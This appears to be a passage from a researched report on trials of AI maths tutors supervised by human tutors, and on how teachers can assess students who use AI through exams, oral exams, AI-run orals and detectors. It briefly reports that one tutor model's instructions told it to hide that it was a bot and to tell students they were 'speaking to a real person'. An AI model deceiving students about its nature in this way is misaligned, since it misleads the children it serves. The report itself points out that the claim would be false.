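All five tutors interviewed mentioned the pace. When a student found the right answer, LearnLM would ask for an explanation, and the student would get annoyed and lose interest. In one case, the tutor deleted the request and gave the explanation instead. This may have kept the student willing to try the next question, but it also took away reasoning the student could have done. The trial didn't compare edited messages with the original drafts, so nobody knows whether the tutors' changes improved learning.

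After the trial, the tutors reviewed the changed messages and found five factual errors but nothing harmful. In one, LearnLM wrote that a student had chosen "certain" when the student had chosen "impossible". The researchers give the error rate as 0.1% of all drafts. But the review didn't cover the 2,691 messages that tutors had sent unchanged, so the rate excludes any errors that tutors missed in those messages.

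Students then did at least as well with LearnLM and an approving tutor as with a tutor alone:

| Help after a wrong answer | Right on a second try at the same question | Right at least once before leaving the topic | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with an approving tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

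The last column is the best evidence of learning, because students answered that question without help. LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 points on it, with an uncertainty range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. Each topic built on the one before, and students reached the next one on the same day, so the question is an easy test of transfer and doesn't test retention.

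SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* says these results suggest that AI can be a reliable teaching tool on its own. The results can't show that, because LearnLM only reached students through a human tutor.

### A larger trial with a broader test

Eedi and Google DeepMind ran a second trial in ten UK schools from April to July 2026. This time each student got the same kind of help throughout. Eedi's *Launched* describes four groups. The first did practice questions and watched recorded explanations, Eedi's standard help. The second chatted with an AI tutor whose every message a human tutor reviewed. The third chatted with a reviewed AI tutor that also had information about the student's past work. The fourth chatted with human tutors who had no AI. In all three tutoring groups, a chat opened only after a wrong answer.

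The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports findings released by Eedi, with comments from its chief impact officer, Bibi Groot. Among the 1,179 students, those with any kind of tutoring answered 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% after standard help. Students did about as well with the AI as with human tutors, so LearnLM's small lead from 2025 did not reappear. The two results are not quite comparable, because the earlier lead was on questions from the next topic.

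The students also took Star Maths, a standardised test, before and after. Neither kind of tutoring raised their scores more than the standard help did. Students with human tutors scored slightly lower than the rest, perhaps because they covered less material in more depth. Giving the AI details of each student's past work also made little difference. Groot attributes this to the AI already having information about the misconception behind each wrong answer.

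This result counts against a large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a small one. Only 916 students took both tests. In registering the trial, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) assumed that starting scores would explain about half the variation in final scores. If the 916 students split between the groups in the planned proportions, about 572 had an AI tutor and 172 had standard help, which gives:

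margin of error = 1.96 × √0.5 × √(1/572 + 1/172) ≈ 0.12 SD

Students had 30 to 35 minutes a week for ten weeks, or five to six hours in total. At the rate Oreopoulos and Low estimated for Khan Academy practice, 0.0072 SD an hour, that would raise scores by about 0.04 SD, a third of the margin of error. Schools should still take the result seriously, because most tutoring companies measure whether students get the next question right, and here a clear gain on that measure came with no visible gain on a broad test.

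Girls with either kind of tutor tended to score slightly higher on Star Maths than girls with standard help. Boys with a tutor scored lower than boys without one, especially if the tutor was human. The researchers call this tentative and suggest that some boys may take a chat after every mistake as a sign of failure, and that text chat may favour confident readers and writers. Comparing the effect on girls with the effect on boys roughly doubles the margin of error, to about 0.24 SD, which is more than the effect of most mathematics software. The public part of the registration doesn't mention a comparison by gender, so this looks like something to test in the next trial.

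Both trials may also understate the difference between an AI and a human tutor. Three of the five tutors interviewed in 2025 said that LearnLM's drafts had taught them something about teaching. One used to try to work out the misconception for the student, but had started asking students why they chose their answer. In 2026 the tutors again moved between groups, this time from day to day. If they used what they had learned from the AI when teaching the "human only" group, those students were getting some of the AI's teaching.

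### What approval costs

Tutors in the 2025 trial mixed the two roles within the same hour, so the researchers couldn't measure how long each took. They ran a small exercise afterwards instead. Six tutors worked as usual while six others played students and opened a new chat every minute. The exercise stopped when a tutor pressed a help button or left a student waiting for more than a minute. The number of sessions a tutor can handle is then

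sessions per hour = 60 × (chats at once) / (minutes per chat)

| | Tutor alone | Tutor approving drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per chat | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Chats at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Tutor's time per session | 102 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Cost per session, at £35.29 an hour | £1.00 | £0.86 |

Approving drafts therefore saved a tutor about 15 seconds per session, or 14% of the cost. LearnLM cost less than half a penny per session, so more than 99% of the cost is still the tutor's pay, and cheaper models will hardly reduce the total.

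In the trial, the 74 students in the tutoring group had 971 chats in seven weeks, a little under two a week each, not counting chats they asked for themselves. At 86p a chat, that is roughly £60 per student over a 38-week school year, compared with about £70 for tutors working alone. Both cost far less than intensive human tutoring, mainly because the chats are so short, but several times as much as the Khanmigo programme in Tennessee.

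The real cost of approval is probably higher. The exercise assumed a steady stream of students, but in a school a whole class starts work at once, and the tutors on call have little to do before and after. It also measured tutors working at their limit in a short session, with colleagues posing as students. Groot told The 74 that keeping expert tutors in the loop is expensive and "not a scalable solution".

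### Does the approver keep checking?

A tutor who approves three messages out of four could be reading carefully and finding little to change, or could have stopped reading. The approval rate would be the same in both cases.

In the exercise, a tutor has 87 seconds per session. An approved session contained about eight drafts, which leaves about 11 seconds for each. In that time the tutor has to read the student's reply and the draft, decide whether the draft is right for this student, and rewrite it in about a quarter of cases. Tutors in the trial caught one factual error in roughly 720 drafts. At 11 seconds each, that is one error in more than two hours of continuous approving, and people are known to be bad at watching for such rare faults.

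Most of the tutors' changes concerned pace, clarity and tone, which suggests that they were following the conversations. But a tutor can follow a student's mood without checking the arithmetic. The tutors' average comfort with AI tools also rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5 over seven weeks, and one said, "I got to the point of being disappointed" when a session came without the drafts. That trust may be deserved, but it can also lead people to stop checking.

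If the human tutors caught only one error in five, LearnLM would have made about 25 errors, in roughly one chat out of 19. That rate would still be tolerable for an AI mathematics tutor with the answer in its instructions, and most of the errors would do little harm. Missing as many errors would matter more in a subject without an answer key, or in messages about a student's safety.

Researchers could measure this fairly easily. They could mix deliberately wrong drafts in with the real ones and count how many the human tutors catch, or have a second person check a sample of the unchanged messages. They could also report the share of changed messages each week, since a steady fall with the same model would be a warning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* includes none of these checks. Until someone does them, a school with a legal duty to oversee the AI tutor can't assume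 that having a human approve every message catches errors.

### Advising a human tutor

Another arrangement makes it harder for human tutors to let their attention drift, because they have to choose each reply. Tutor CoPilot, which Stanford University researchers developed, offers the tutor three possible replies to a student's mistake. The tutor can pick one, edit it or ask for new ones. The researchers tested it in chat-based mathematics tutoring between March and May 2024, with more than 700 tutors and about 1,000 students in a school district in the southern United States.

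*Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports that students whose tutors had Tutor CoPilot were 4 percentage points more likely to master a session's topic than students whose tutors did not. The gain was up to 9 points for students of less experienced and lower-rated tutors. According to the SCALE Initiative, tutors with the tool were also 10 points more likely to ask students to explain their thinking, while the others relied more on general encouragement. This is a plausible reason for the gain, and it fits what the Eedi tutors said about learning from LearnLM's questions.

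The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year. It doesn't save staff time, since each tutor still runs the chat, so a district would buy it to improve its tutors rather than to serve more students. The researchers roughly estimate that a full year of use might raise standardised test scores by 0.024 SD, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 51st, but the trial didn't measure this. Tutors complained that some suggestions used language unsuited to the student's grade.

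These results show what an AI adds to a person, which depends a good deal on the person. Experienced tutors gained less, presumably because they already did most of what the tool suggested.

### Keeping students at work

A human supervisor can also leave the teaching to the AI and look after the student. The human tutors did only this in the two trials by Robinson and colleagues. Children in both groups had time set aside for the same AI reading platform, and one group also met with a tutor, two to five children at a time. Tutored sessions began with a ten-minute check-in, followed by 15 minutes of reading on the platform and a short reflection. The children without a tutor were supposed to read for the full 30 minutes.

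In one district, 174 children in grades 1 to 5 took part after school, with programme staff as tutors. In the other, 181 children in grades 1 to 3 took part during the school day, and the tutors were middle-school students who were good at English.

| | After school, staff as tutors | In school, older students as tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a week on the platform without a tutor | 2.2 | 5.2 |
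| Extra minutes a week with a tutor | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Stories read a week without a tutor | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Extra stories a week with a tutor | 0.20 (+71%) | 0.92 (+80%) |
| Extra minutes over the whole study | about 22 | about 98 |

Children with a tutor used the platform more, even though their sessions left half as much time for it. But the percentage increases are large mainly because the starting figures were so low. The platform's maker says that students usually need at least 30 minutes a week to benefit, and even the children with tutors were far below that. Reading scores did not improve in either district, and the estimates were slightly negative, though not statistically significant. With only 22 extra minutes of reading over the whole programme, an improvement was unlikely. So these trials show that a person can get children to use an AI tutor more, but they hardly test whether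 using it more teaches them to read.

The tutors didn't make children any more likely to try the platform. The software may cause some of the reluctance. In *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, a parent describes a daughter who stumbled over the word "usually" while reading to a program called Amira. Amira made her repeat and define the word, though she knew its meaning and had only misread it. Her brother looked at the screen and refused to begin. A person listening to the girl would probably have let her read on. Getting the boy to start is a different job, and the article cites a brief that found proven intensive tutoring depends on "a relationship that keeps students showing up and engaged".

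### Working alone and calling for help

An AI tutor without a human supervisor can do about as well as a human tutor in some settings. In the GRE study, Northcutt and colleagues found that students gained as much from AI tutors as from human ones, even though nobody approved the AI's messages. The human tutors planned from the same information as the AI, and neither saw the final test. But people preparing for the GRE have chosen to study. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that teaching mathematics with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

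Eedi began testing this arrangement in schools in September 2026. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers a trial in 28 UK schools with about 15,000 students in Years 7 to 9, aged 11 to 14. Within each school, year groups were randomly assigned to use Eedi or have their usual lessons, with 42 year groups in each condition overall. When a student answers wrongly, the AI opens a conversation with them directly.

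Having tutors take over only some chats, instead of approving every message, could save a great deal of staff time. If about 7,500 students use the platform and chat as often as those in the 2025 trial, they will have about 14,000 chats a week. Approving every message would take around 340 tutor hours a week. Taking over one chat in twenty, at the speed tutors managed alone, would take about 20 hours, though difficult cases would surely take longer.

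Without an approver, rare failures reach students. The 2025 review found no harmful drafts, but even if tutors had checked all 3,617 perfectly, that result would be compatible with a true rate of one in 1,200. With eight messages in each of 14,000 chats, that could mean up to about 90 harmful messages a week. The true number may well be zero, but the earlier trial was too small to establish that. The model's instructions also need care. The 2025 instructions had LearnLM hide that it was a bot and remind rude students that they were "speaking to a real person". That claim was at least half true while a tutor approved each message, but it would be false for an AI working alone.

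Much then depends on what prompts a person to step in. According to The 74, Eedi relies on people only if a conversation goes wrong, so software has to detect the problem first. In Goel's registration, a human tutor joins when the student asks for help. Struggling students are often the least likely to ask, as the Khanmigo messages suggested, and a student in distress may not ask at all.

The main outcome is again the Star Maths test, with separate results for students from low-income families. The researchers expect to detect a gain of about 0.17 to 0.24 SD over the school year. Khanmigo's gain in Tennessee was less than half of that, so finding no clear gain in 2027 wouldn't rule out a benefit the size of Khanmigo's. The trial compares the AI tutor with usual lessons, so it can't show what students lose when no human tutor approves the AI's messages. Measuring that would require another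 group of students using the same AI tutor with a person approving its messages.

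## How can teachers assess students who use AI?

In an introductory statistics course, 120 students might hand in a weekly problem set, write a data report and sit a final exam, and the lecturer combines these into a grade. Other people then draw conclusions from the grade. The lecturer of next year's course assumes that a student with a B can read a table of regression results, and an employer may assume that the same student could analyse a customer survey.

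*Validity* is how far a score supports the conclusions people draw from it. A lecturer can mark a problem set fairly and still produce a score of low validity, because the score describes the work but people use it to judge the student. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, argues that universities should worry less about whether a human wrote a piece of work and more about what the assessment shows about the student now that everyone has AI. The argument builds on work by Phillip Dawson and colleagues, who hold that validity matters more than cheating.

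### What a homework score can still show

Some made-up numbers show how a homework score loses its value. Suppose 70% of the statistics students can solve the week's problems alone. Without AI, 90% of them get a high mark, and so do 20% of the others, who copy from friends or get lucky. The share of high marks that belong to students who can do the work is then

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.91

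If every student has a chatbot, and 85% of those who can't do the problems also get a high mark, the share of high-scoring students who can do them falls to about 0.71. That is barely above the 0.70 the lecturer could have guessed before marking anything. An honest student's high mark also loses its value, because nobody can tell it from the others.

Homework scores probably still give teachers some information about what students understand, even when students use AI. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a survey in which 94% of UK undergraduates said they used AI to help with assessed work, but many of them will have done some of the thinking themselves. Homework was imperfect evidence before chatbots too. The paper also cites a 2021 study in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automatic tests struggled to explain their own code.

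A teacher may want to measure what a student can do without AI or what the student can do with it. For example, next year's lecturer needs students who understand what a confidence interval is, while an employer may only care whether the survey analysis is correct. A score for one ability is poor evidence of the other, so a school that wants to measure both usually needs two kinds of assessment.

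### Telling students how much AI they may use

The easiest approach is to set rules for AI use. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) describes the best-known set, the AI Assessment Scale by Perkins and colleagues, which has five levels from "No AI" to "AI Exploration". The teacher picks a level for each task and tells the students. Institutions around the world use the scale, which is available in more than thirty languages. Other institutions use a traffic-light version. Of the 55 policy documents that Ansari collected, mostly from universities and weighted towards the UK, 31 define named categories of AI use.

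The statistics lecturer could label the problem sets "No AI", but a student at home could still paste them into a chatbot. Corbin, Dawson and Liu, in *Talk is cheap*, criticise such rules for changing what teachers tell students while leaving the task unchanged. A summary by Duke Kunshan University quotes their definition of these rules, whose success "depends entirely on student awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance". The middle levels of a scale have a further problem, because a student allowed to plan an essay with AI can just as easily use it to write one.

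JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), which sets out the rules that the main UK exam boards share for coursework, requires students to declare their AI use. They must name the tool and the date, keep an uneditable copy of their questions and the tool's answers, and explain how they used it. They get no credit where AI use means they haven't met the marking criteria themselves. Students can therefore lose marks by declaring AI use that a teacher wouldn't have noticed. Ansari found only limited evidence on declarations, but it suggests that many students don't complete them even when they have to.

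Carrigan (2026) replies to Corbin and colleagues that clear rules still help, because they let teachers and students talk about AI, allow norms to form, and make it possible to target malpractice procedures more precisely. This seems right. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) cites research in which time pressure and unclear expectations played a large part in students' accounts of disallowed use, so clearer rules should prevent some of it, and they make it fairer to penalise the rest. But in the made-up example, a rule raises the 0.71 only to the extent that the weaker students obey it.

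### Secure and open assessment

A *secure assessment* is held under conditions that let the school know who did the work and with what help. An *open assessment* has no such conditions, so nobody can rule out AI use. The University of Sydney is moving all its assessments into these two "lanes", in stages that began in 2025. Secure assessments are supervised in person, and the examiner decides whether to allow AI. In open assessments, staff may not ban or restrict AI, according to university slides that list 13 secure and 16 open types of task. The university couldn't enforce a ban there, so it would disadvantage only the students who obeyed it.

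Australia's higher-education regulator, TEQSA, commissioned similar advice from a group of academics. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) call it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty, and describe three ways to organise secure assessment. A university can put a secure task in every course, spread fewer secure tasks across the whole degree, or mix the two. The advice isn't binding, but Australian universities must show that their graduates have learned what the degree promises. Dawson and Liu are among the paper's eight authors, so it doesn't independently support their criticism of rules.

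Where every course has its own secure task, Lodge and colleagues recommend that students must pass the task to pass the course. This matters more than it may seem to. Suppose open work counts for 60% of the statistics grade and a supervised exam for 40%. A student who hands in excellent AI-written work and understands almost nothing could get 95 and 20:

0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 20 = 65

That is a comfortable pass. If students also have to pass the exam itself, this one fails.

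A university that spreads secure tasks across a degree needs fewer of them, and the tasks can test skills that take several courses to build. This approach suits medicine and other tightly structured degrees. Where students choose freely among many courses, the university struggles to make sure that everyone completes enough secure tasks, and Lodge and colleagues know of few successful examples.

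Secure tasks can produce valid grades even if students don't practise. If the problem sets are open and count for little, students may hand them to a chatbot and discover at the exam how little they learned, as the Chinese students did. Sydney expects its staff to teach students how to learn alongside AI. That may work, but the policy is too new for there to be good evidence.

### Supervised written exams

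Researchers who want to know what students can do alone nearly always give them a supervised written test, and schools have the same reasons to do so. Everyone answers the same questions, the test can cover most of the course, and a few staff can watch a whole room.

In England, Bauckham (2026), head of the exams regulator Ofqual, told exam boards in *Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham March 2026* to check more rigorously that coursework is the student's own. Detected cases of malpractice were still fairly few, but teachers worried about how many went undetected. In April, Ofqual advised boards in *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) that they might have to remove or replace an assessment if no proportionate safeguard would work.

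By November the exam regulator, Ofqual, was preparing to change some coursework. Its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) announces coming proposals for A-level history and the three A-level English subjects, which students usually take at 18. Ofqual's consultation document *Part 2* (2026) proposes assessing most subjects entirely by exam in the GCSEs that schools will teach from 2029. Art and design would still be assessed entirely by coursework, and English language would keep a separate speaking assessment.

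Exams measure some skills badly. Ofqual noted in its April advice that students can't show the full range of research skills without internet access. A statistics student in an exam hall can interpret a table of results but can't spend a week checking survey data for duplicate responses. An exam grade is better evidence that a student knows the methods than that the student can carry out a project.

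Supervised exams are not completely secure either. Over three years, almost half of the roughly 5,000 malpractice cases reported to Ofqual each year involved phones or other devices in exam rooms. The regulator also worries about AI-enabled wearables, and expects exam boards to train invigilators by summer 2027 to spot them.

Some teachers still assign take-home work but try to make it harder for AI. Ofqual's advice mentions tasks tied to a specific context or data set, which AI tools "may be less able" to handle. This is weak protection, since a student can usually paste the context in along with the question. Ansari distinguishes changes that only slow AI use for a while from changes that give real assurance, and making a task more specific is the first kind.

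### Oral exams

In an oral exam, the examiner can ask follow-up questions, so a student can't easily pass off a report they don't understand. The examiner can therefore test understanding of project work that is too large for a written exam. But oral exams are slow. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), the report of an online workshop on computing courses, identifies scale as the most consistent objection to them.

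Sarne and colleagues cite a programming course of 628 students in which 21 staff gave each student two five-minute oral exams. The conversations took about 105 staff hours, and the work around them added about 70%, for a total of about 180 hours.

Examiners also differ in strictness. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), which summarises the research on oral exams in computing, reports that consistency depends on giving examiners a script. In large courses where teaching assistants ran the oral exams, students' stress fell after the first exam.

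*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory programming course at Utah State University that held weekly oral exams. In autumn 2025, its 96 students could use AI as they liked, but within 48 hours of each assignment's deadline, each student had to spend 15 minutes explaining the program to a teaching assistant or the instructor. The conversation counted for 70% of the assignment's mark and the program for 30%. The interviews took about 24 hours a week, and the instructor cancelled one class in three and moved the lectures to video to make room for them.

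Students pasted in more of their code than a year earlier, which suggests more AI use. Their average written exam scores were about 2% higher than in previous years, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fowles and colleagues conclude that the interviews appear to reduce the harm from AI. The comparison can't establish this, because earlier students were banned from using AI, though some probably used it anyway, and no group could use AI freely without the interviews. It is still encouraging that exam results did not fall.

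### Letting an AI ask the questions

AI can run oral exams much more cheaply than people can. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, gave AI-run final exams to 73 students in a New York University course. A voice agent asked each student about their project and then about a case from the course. Three language models scored the transcript, read one another's assessments and revised their scores, and a final model call combined the scores. A 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40 at the standard rate for extra calls.

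In the first group, the three models gave identical scores on 29% of the items before they read one another's reasons and on 74% afterwards. This doesn't show that the scores were right, because the models had just read each other's arguments and models can share the same mistakes, as those that Cohn and colleagues tested did. The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked the first group's exams, and the instructor's marks came closest to those of the most lenient model. The instructor then read the stricter models' evidence and accepted most of their scores, so this wasn't an independent check. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that they have not compared the scores with blind marking by experts.

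The exam also had faults that a careful trial by staff could have caught. In the first group, the agent asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns. The agent was also told to choose one of eight cases at random, but it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams, so students could have told each other which case to expect. Using ordinary code to pick the case fixed this problem.

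A more basic weakness is that students took the exam at home. They had to record themselves, but another AI could have fed them answers through an earpiece, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that they can't fully prevent this. The exam was an open assessment by Sydney's definition.

Sarne and colleagues used AI-run exams in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel in spring 2026. The exams took place in a recorded room, with 247 students and 546 sittings. Students could use AI to write their programs. In each exam, an AI examiner asked three questions about specific lines of the student's code, making the next question harder or easier depending on the answer. Students had 16 minutes and typed their replies. One model scored the code without seeing the exam, and another scored the exam without direct access to the code. The exam counted for 75% of the grade and the code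 for 25%. The models cost at most $1.37 per sitting on average.

The quality of a student's code was almost unrelated to how well the student explained it, with a correlation of −0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The exam score had a correlation of 0.42 with the student's average grade across the degree. Nearly all scores on the course's automatic tests were at the top of the scale, so they barely distinguished between students.

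This is good evidence that the exam measured something the code didn't show, but weaker evidence that it measured understanding of the code, since students who write clearly and think quickly tend to do well in any exam and have good grades too. Sarne and colleagues also haven't compared the exam scores with scores from human examiners.

In one case, a student's code showed strong signs of being AI-generated, but the student explained it step by step and scored 92 on the exam. In another, a student couldn't explain a line in the program they had submitted and then said they hadn't written it. The system referred that case to staff but still gave a score of 69, which would be a pass at many universities.

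### The Stanford tutorials

An oral exam at the end of term shows which students didn't learn. Weekly tutorials might help more students learn by having them explain their homework a few days after they hand it in. Duchi, Hartog and Sun (*What's Old Is New*, 2026) tested this in an introductory probability course at Stanford in spring 2026, using small-group teaching modeled on that of Oxford and Cambridge.

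All students attended the same lectures, got the same six homework problems a week, and sat the same midterm and final exams in class. The researchers grouped students who had the same score on a 12-question test from the first day, then randomly assigned about half the students to tutorials. The control students handed in homework for marking. The staff advised them not to use AI and offered them an optional weekly problem-solving class that lasted as long as a tutorial.

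The tutorial students also had to hand in their homework, but nobody marked it. Instead, they met in groups of four for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant or the professor, and each solved a new version of a homework problem at the board without notes. In one homework problem, students had to find the chance of getting a flush in Texas hold'em, which means five cards of one suit among the seven available. In the tutorial version, they had to find the chance that two bridge partners hold at least ten cards of one suit between them. The reasoning is much the same, but remembering the first answer doesn't help with the second.

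Students didn't know which problem was theirs until their turn came, so they had to prepare every problem. If someone got stuck, the others could help. The tutor gave each student 0, 1 or 2 for preparation and effort, so a prepared student who got stuck could score as well as one who didn't. These scores replaced the homework mark.

| Exam | Tutorial students | Control students | Difference, allowing for the first-day test |
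|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm | 72.7% | 58.4% | 14.9 points |
| Final | 59.5% | 50.0% | 11.4 points |

The margin of error puts the gain on the final exam between about 4 and 19 points. The width of that range implies that exam scores among students with the same first-day score had a standard deviation (SD) of about 15 points, so the gain was roughly 0.8 SD. The gain would be somewhat smaller relative to the spread of the whole class, but still well above the 0.3 SD average for human tutoring.

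The effect was large and the course was small, so the gain will probably be smaller elsewhere. The analysis covers the 66 of 80 students who agreed to share their data, though Duchi and colleagues report that the full results agree with it. Tutorial students probably spent more time with staff, since the control group could skip its weekly class. The researchers didn't record how much AI either group used, so the trial can't show whether tutorials work by discouraging copying or would have worked just as well in 2015, before students had ChatGPT. Explaining at the board, solving unfamiliar problems and getting personal attention could each account for part of the gain.

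The effort score would be poor evidence of a student's ability, and Duchi and colleagues don't use it that way. The exams measure ability, and the tutorials give students a reason to prepare for them. This addresses the main weakness of open homework, but it takes a lot of staff time. Each hour of tutoring serves four students, so a university needs fewer than four students per weekly hour of teaching-assistant time if assistants are also to have time to prepare. Stanford has 1.5 to 2. Large public universities in the United States have about 3 to 4, which leaves little or no time for preparation, although tutorials also replace some marking and office hours. Stanford's assistants worked ten hours a week and ran four tutorials each, and strong senior undergraduates also led some groups.

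### Marking drafts and process

A teacher can also ask for the plan, drafts, notes and any chat records, and grade how the work developed. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* recommends this for tasks that allow AI. In Ansari's sample, 21 of the 55 policy documents mention checking work by talking to students or looking at their process. For the statistics report, students might list the analyses they tried and explain why they dropped some.

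Asking students to hand in drafts and chat records can teach good habits, and a teacher who reads an early draft can still change how the student works. But the drafts and records are weak evidence of who did the thinking, because a chatbot can write a clumsy first draft and a better second one as easily as a finished report, and students choose which chat records to hand in. Reading three drafts from each of 120 students, at ten minutes per draft, takes 60 hours.

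A student's writing process is much better evidence when the teacher sees it. A short secure assessment could have students write part of the report in class, or meet the teacher for a few minutes to explain what changed between two drafts.

### Grading how students judge AI output

If students will work with AI all their lives, schools may want to grade how well they use it. A teacher can require students to use a chatbot and ask them to check its work, fix it and justify what they kept. TEQSA's latest guidance, announced in *New resource for gen AI and assurances of learning*, focuses on the judgement and critical thinking this takes. In its April advice, Ofqual accepts that using AI can be part of what a qualification tests, provided the exam board sets clear limits and protects the parts where AI would be inappropriate.

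In the statistics course, students might get a chatbot's summary of a drug trial that reads "p = 0.03, so there is a 3% chance that the drug has no effect." This is a common misreading of the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the drug has no effect. A student who spots and corrects the error has shown both statistical knowledge and some willingness to question a confident claim.

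If students do this at home, though, they can ask another chatbot to find the mistake. Strong current models rarely make this kind of error, so the teacher has to plant one, and a model asked to look for it will usually find it. The task works better on paper in a supervised exam, where students don't need AI to do it.

Grading what students produce with AI is harder. When everyone has a strong model, most of the work may be good and the marks may bunch near the top, as the automatic test scores did at Bar-Ilan. To tell students apart, the teacher needs tasks where the model alone does noticeably worse than a capable student working with it. Such tasks are becoming rarer in introductory courses, and the teacher may have to replace them every year.

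### Disability and exam anxiety

Moving marks from coursework to exams and orals removes the format that suits some students best. At home, a student with chronic pain can take breaks and a student with dyslexia can reread a question as often as needed. The newsletter writer themindfile argues in *The off-ramp* that Sydney's two lanes will therefore undo inclusive teaching, because only the secure tasks count as proof of learning. This is a serious objection, but people won't trust a grade from an open task that any chatbot could do, so disabled students need secure assessments that they can take on fair terms.

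Those terms should depend partly on what the grade is meant to measure. A statistics grade should reflect knowledge of statistics, so an accommodation that removes the effect of slow handwriting or a stammer makes the grade more valid. In a conference interpreting course, however, unlimited time would change what the grade means, because interpreters have to keep up with the speaker.

AI-run oral exams affect students differently. At New York University, 83% of the first group and 63% of the second found the exam more stressful than a written one. Between the two groups, the faults were reduced and a calm preset voice replaced a clone of a professor's voice, which students had called "condescending". Some students with accommodations for anxiety said that the AI examiner was less stressful than other exams. But some international students found it hard to put their thoughts into English under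 pressure, and an oral exam rewards speed more than a written one does. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think a wider rollout needs adjustable time and pacing, an ungraded practice run, a choice of voice, and a text version.

Bar-Ilan's exam already had some of this. Students typed their answers in their choice of Hebrew or English, and those entitled to extra time automatically got 19 minutes instead of 16. If a student wrote that they were panicking or couldn't continue, the examiner was set to stop at once without a grade and alert a teaching assistant, who could arrange another sitting. Nobody triggered this during the course, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works. It also depends on students in distress saying so in writing.

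Tutorials may be gentler, since students can help each other and don't lose marks for mistakes. A student who freezes at a whiteboard could still do badly every week, and would need another way to show that they have prepared, such as going through the problem alone with the tutor. In England, Ofqual (2026) proposes stronger accessibility requirements for exam boards and a cap on exam time. The cap would cut about 2.5 to 3 hours of exams for a student taking eight or nine GCSEs.

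### Choosing for a course of 120 students

For the statistics course, the staff time works out roughly as follows.

| Assessment | Staff time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour written exam | About 36 hours | Three invigilators, 15 minutes to mark each paper |
| One 15-minute oral per student | 30 hours, or about 52 with organisation | One examiner, and the overhead of the 628-student course |
| The same oral with two examiners | 60 hours before organisation | |
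| One AI-run oral per student | 4 to 8 hours to write the exam, plus checking | $160 to $200 in AI costs |
| Weekly 15-minute interviews | 30 hours a week | As at Utah State |
| Weekly tutorials of four | 25 hours a week | As at Stanford |

An oral exam on the data report takes less extra staff time than it seems to, because it can replace the marking. If staff now spend 15 minutes reading and grading each of 120 reports, they already spend 30 hours. They could instead skim each report, question the student about it for 15 minutes, and give most of the marks for the answers. One examiner would need most of a working week, but four teaching assistants could do it in about eight hours each, plus time to organise the exams.

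A 15-minute oral exam leaves time for perhaps three questions, so a written exam has to cover the course, and students should have to pass it. Teachers can then use the oral to check whether students understand their own projects. If every student has different data, those who go first can't tell the others much that is useful.

Four examiners won't be equally strict, even with a shared script. If the lecturer assigns students to them at random, comparing their average marks gives a rough check on strictness. With 30 students each and a standard deviation of 15 marks, the averages of two equally strict examiners could differ by about 8 marks by chance. If the gap is larger, the lecturer has reason to listen to some recordings again.

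An AI examiner could do the same job for the price of a few textbooks, and it would save time. But until someone compares its scores with those of experts who grade without seeing them, it makes more sense to use it for practice, or to pick out the students a person should talk to, than to let it decide who passes.

If the department can afford more staff, the Stanford results make weekly tutorials a better use of the money than second examiners, because students may learn more as well as get a more accurate grade. The course would need 30 tutorials a week, or eight teaching assistants if staffed as at Stanford. A university with four students per assistant-hour would have 30 assistant-hours a week, and tutorials would take 25 of them. Holding tutorials every other week would halve the cost, but we can't tell from the Stanford trial how much of the gain would remain.

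## Can software show who did the work and what was learned?

Supervised exams and tutorials take so much staff time that students will continue to do most of their work unsupervised. AI-text detectors and writing-history tools provide evidence about who wrote that work, and an AI tutor's logs provide evidence about what the student learned. These tools can give teachers a number that looks certain, and teachers can use Bayes' theorem to judge how much to trust it.

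### What a flag is worth

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a claim has probability p before the evidence turns up. The evidence turns up with probability a if the claim is true, and with probability b if it is false. Then

probability of the claim, given the evidence = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

In words, take all the cases in which the evidence turns up, and ask in what share of them the claim is true.

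Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays, AI wrote 100 of them, and a detector catches 80 of those. If the detector's *false-positive rate*, the share of human-written essays it flags, is 1%, it also flags 9 of the other 900 essays. Then 9 of its 89 flags are wrong, so about 10% of the flagged students are innocent. At a rate of 5%, 45 of 125 flags are wrong, or more than a third.

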